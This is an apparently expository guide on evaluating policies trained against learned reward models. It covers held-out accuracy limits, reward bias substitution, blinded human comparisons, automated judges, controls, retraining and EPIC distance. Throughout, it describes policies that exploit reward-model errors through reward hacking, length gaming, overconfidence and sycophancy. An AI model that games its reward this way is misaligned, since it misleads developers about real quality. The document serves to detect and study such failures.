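Developers set any limit on optimisation by guessing at reward model errors that nobody has measured, so after training they still have to check whether the policy has improved or has only learned to score well. The usual test, how well the reward model predicts held-out comparisons, can't show which has happened.

### Why held-out accuracy is weak evidence

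A developer with 100 comparisons might hold out 20 for testing. If the reward model predicts 16 of them correctly, its measured accuracy is 80%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so the model could be excellent or only a little better than guessing.

More test comparisons would narrow the interval, but the pairs would still come from behaviour that existed before optimisation. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 proof by Lukas Fluri and colleagues that limiting a reward model's expected error does not in general guarantee low regret. Regret is the true reward lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. In the earlier three-option example, the reward model was correct on 98% of test pairs, yet heavy optimisation cut the true reward almost to zero.

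A reward model's accuracy partly predicts how well a policy optimised against it will do. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on preference data with different proportions of flipped labels, and used each in turn as the gold reward for the other nine. They then measured what fraction of the achievable gain each optimised policy obtained. The rank correlation between this fraction and the reward model's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, but reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. For reinforcement learning, the most informative test pairs compared a very good response with a middling one, so a developer with only 20 test comparisons should not use them on easy pairs.

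*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split between best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 performance was 0.87. In reinforcement learning, all the decent reward models led to about equally good policies, provided they shared a starting model and training prompts with the policy. Reward models built on a different starting model often failed to improve the policy, even with top benchmark scores.

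Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model of almost any accuracy can give the initial policy's responses nearly equal scores, and so raise the true reward much more slowly than another reward model would. A policy that performs poorly may therefore have learned slowly without exploiting the reward.

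There is less evidence for personalised rewards. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 test pairs built from questions by different users. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the user's criteria and one that avoided them. Human annotators rated both types of answer highly for general quality, but on the user's own criteria they gave the first type about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

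No reward model exceeded 76% accuracy in any of the three subject areas. Five methods for personalised reward modelling, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, scored between 49% and 68%. These figures are weak evidence about few-shot adaptation because the reward models had no information about the user in the main test, so they could succeed only where the user's wishes matched general taste.

Ma and colleagues also optimised a small language model against six general reward models, and a larger model judged the answers by each user's criteria. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. This is hardly evidence of any relationship, because six reward models in random order would reach 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. The reported confidence intervals, roughly 3 points either side, are for the accuracy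 of each reward model, not the correlation across the six. Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor, and it did do better than two older ones, whose correlations were at most 0.14.

### When correcting one bias creates another

Rerunning the same tests after correcting a reward for a bias can mislead a developer, as Lamparth and colleagues show. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a public reward model, with and without a penalty on length. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, and left accuracy on multiple-choice questions unchanged. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither, so the penalty was responsible.

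Reward bias substitution occurs when correcting one bias redirects the optimisation towards another. For example, a length penalty probably discourages hedging, and reward models tend to favour answers that sound confident.

They also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the set. To see why, suppose a reward model overrates both length and confidence, and a length penalty changes its scores as follows.

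| Type of answer | True reward | Learned reward before penalty | Learned reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and careful | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Short and careful | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Short and overconfident | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Two developers optimise against these rewards using exponential weighting with λ = 1. Both reference policies give long answers half the time, but one almost never gives overconfident answers and the other often does.

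| Overconfident answers from the reference policy | From the optimised policy, before and after the penalty | True reward, before and after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06% and 0.4% | 0.56 and 0.86 |
| 20% | 12% and 53% | 0.47 and 0.38 |

The penalty helps one developer and harms the other. Both have the same reward model, so any fixed test set gives them the same result.

The outcomes differ only in what the optimised policies produce. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a developer can tell them apart by comparing policies trained before and after the correction, if the comparison covers the true reward and the other features a policy might exploit. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and repeating the test with a second reference policy. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence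 to certify success.

### Asking for fresh comparisons

The most direct check is to ask the person to compare the optimised policy with the reference policy. Both policies respond to the same new prompts, or start from the same positions, and the person sees the results in random order without knowing which policy produced which. The developer does not use these answers in any later fit of the reward model.

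Suppose the person would prefer the optimised policy 60% of the time. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this, and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when the true rate is 50%. The standard formula gives the number of comparisons:

n = [ (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5) ]² ≈ 194

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The total number of comparisons may well exceed the number of labels used to adapt the reward model. Larger differences take far fewer comparisons to detect. A true rate of 55% takes 783, 70% takes 47 and 80% takes about 20. The same numbers apply to a policy that has got worse, with true rates of 45%, 30% and 20%.

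The next table shows what smaller checks can detect. The second column is the number of wins needed for a significant result.

| Comparisons | Wins needed | Chance of detecting a 60% preference | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 42% | 80% |
| 40 | 27 | 21% | 70% | 98% |
| 100 | 61 | 46% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

With 20 comparisons, a developer can detect that a policy has become much worse, but will usually miss a modest decline. If the optimised policy wins 12 of the 20, the 95% interval for its true win rate runs from 39% to 78%. The developer can conclude that the policy has not collapsed, but not that it has improved. The 40 test labels in the earlier schedule for 200 comparisons have the same limitation to a lesser degree.

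The developer should choose the number of comparisons in advance, because checking for significance after every answer and stopping at the first favourable result makes a false positive much more likely. Rare faults are also easy to miss. If 20 randomly chosen outputs contain no fault, the true fault rate could still be as high as 14%. Even after 194 outputs with no fault, it could be as high as 1.5%.

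### Comparing the learned reward with an independent judge

An automated judge can score thousands of outputs that the person has no time to compare. The developer saves the policy at intervals during training, then plots its learned reward and the judge's score against its KL divergence from the reference policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats the gap between the two curves as the degree of over-optimisation. The gap measures this only if both scores are on the same scale, and scores from separately fitted reward models generally aren't. It is safer to compare the directions of the curves. If the learned reward keeps rising after the judge's score has levelled off or fallen, the policy is probably exploiting the reward.

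Comparing only average rewards can miss exploitation. Wolf and colleagues point out that errors among the highest rewards affect optimisation more than errors elsewhere, so they compare the full distributions of the two rewards. A simpler check is whether the judge also rates the tenth of outputs with the highest learned reward above the rest.

The judge has to be independent of the reward model, since two models adapted from the same original can share its mistakes. Even a separate language model may misjudge answers, as could have happened with the policy whose answers praised their own personalisation. The judge also needs information about what this person wants. Ma and colleagues gave their judge a written list of the user's criteria, and it agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of their test pairs. Those pairs were unusually easy, because one answer in each had been designed to ignore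 the criteria. A developer can test a judge on the comparisons the person has already answered, which requires no new labels.

If the policy turns out to be bad, its learned reward can help show why. Tien and colleagues checked whether the learned reward favoured the bad policy over one trained on the true reward. A developer who can't train a policy on the true reward can instead compare the bad behaviour with demonstrations or responses that the person liked. If the reward model scores the bad behaviour higher, the reward is at fault. If it scores the good behaviour higher, the policy training may have failed.

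### Reading the highest-scoring outputs

Someone should also read the outputs, starting with those with the highest learned reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) mentions a 2022 finding by Yuntao Bai and colleagues that their reward model predicted people's choices less well among responses it scored highly.

The developer can compare the trained policy's twenty highest-scoring outputs with twenty ordinary ones from the reference policy and look for features that only the first group has. These might be lists, closing notes or unusually confident claims for a language model, or joint speeds or positions outside the range of the labelled clips for a robot. The developer then counts how often each feature appears under both policies.

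A higher count does not prove exploitation, because the person may want more of that feature. To check, the developer can edit the feature out of a few outputs and ask the person to compare the two versions. If the reward model scores the original much higher but the person has no strong preference for it, the developer has found an exploit and can use the person's comparisons as labels for the next fit.

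### Measuring the original task and running controls

A policy can earn a good preference score while getting worse at a task it could already do, so Marta and colleagues measured their robots' original task and new style separately. For language models, the length-penalty experiment suggests using more than one measure, since multiple-choice accuracy held steady while open answers got worse. At least one measure should test the kind of output the policy will produce in use.

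Even a real improvement may not come from the new labels. In offline robot learning, a reward of zero sometimes worked as well as a reward learned from ten comparisons. Zero reward is a poor control for a language model trained with a KL penalty, because the best policy is then the reference policy. The developer can instead randomly reassign which response won in each comparison, refit the reward model and train again with the same settings. Random reassignment leaves about half the labels unchanged, so repeating the test several times is better.

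When the reward model has been adapted, a policy trained against the unadapted version is often a more useful control. If the person likes that policy just as much, the new labels added little to what the reward model had already learned from other people or tasks.

### Training a new policy from scratch

In the last check, which takes the most compute, the developer freezes the final reward model, trains a new policy on it with a different random seed, and evaluates that policy in the same way as the original. The new policy may exploit faults in the reward model that the original never reached, as Ibarz and colleagues saw in Atari games.

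McKinney and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. They varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of labelling but kept the number of comparisons the same. With more training, the original policy ran better, but new policies trained on the frozen reward ran worse. For each setting, they repeated the reward learning ten times and trained five new policies on each learned reward, so the pattern doesn't depend on one unlucky run.

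The labelled clips may explain this. When the original policy trained for 8 million steps in total, most of the clips showed good running, but when it trained for 1 million, they covered a much wider range of behaviour. A new policy starts out moving almost at random, and a reward model trained mostly on clips of good running may guide it poorly. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and they did not see the same effect in their small grid environments.

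One of those environments had two rooms, and the agent earned the true reward only in the inner one. The original policy rarely left the inner room, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room. With a single reward model, some new policies did better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, with a true reward near zero. Averaging five reward models removed these failures, because a false peak in one model's reward had less effect on the average.

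A later study, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), had better results. Policies retrained on repaired rewards achieved near-optimal results in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for much longer than the original had. The study recommends using the same number of training steps as during the repair. That is sensible advice for getting a good policy, but a developer who wants to know how fragile the reward is should also try a longer run.

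For a language model, the new policy would normally start from the reference policy rather than from random weights. If the new policy fails, the original may still be good. The fresh comparisons matter more than retraining if the developer plans to use only the original policy, in the conditions where they tested it. Retraining matters most when the developer wants to reuse the reward model.

Even successful retraining is little evidence of how a reward model will perform under new conditions. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who prefers A to B and B to C. A reward model that ranks them A, C, B still leads the agent to A, so the policy looks perfect. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, the worst option.

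### Measuring the distance between reward functions

To catch such errors without training a policy, Gleave and colleagues compare reward functions directly. Their measure is the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, distance. It first removes differences that can't affect which policy is best, such as reward shaping for partial progress. For a step from situation s to s′ by action a, the adjusted reward is

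C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [ γ R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ R(S, A, S′) ]

Here γ is the discount factor, and the capital letters S, A and S′ are situations and actions drawn at random. The developer computes the adjusted rewards for both reward functions over a chosen set of steps and finds their correlation ρ. The distance is then

EPIC = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they are equivalent, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. Marta and colleagues report distances from the original drawer reward of 0.327 after fine-tuning and 0.216 after low-rank adaptation, which correspond to correlations of 0.79 and 0.91.

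Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret:

regret ≤ 16 K × (size of the reward) × EPIC / (1 − γ)

K is at least 1, and it is large if either reward's best policy often takes steps that are rare in the chosen set, so the guarantee depends on coverage, as the earlier limits did. The guarantee is also loose. If every reward is 1 or −1, the largest possible regret is 2 / (1 − γ), so the formula is informative only when the distance is below 1/(8K), which is at most 0.125, and neither drawer distance is that small.

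EPIC also draws situations independently, so it can include impossible steps, such as a drawer that jumps from open to closed. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that learned rewards are inaccurate on such steps because they are so unlike the training data. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) prove that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret. This is consistent with the earlier proof, which defines regret differently and covers only the best policy for each reward. Their own measures provide both bounds, but the developer must know how the environment responds to each action.

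All these measures compare against a second reward function, and the true reward is rarely available outside a benchmark. A developer can still measure how far adaptation has moved a reward model from its original. This helps detect forgetting but can't show whether the change matches the new person's wishes. Gleave and colleagues also suggest comparing reward models fitted by different methods and trusting the largest group that agrees. For few-shot adaptation, the methods would also need to start from different models.
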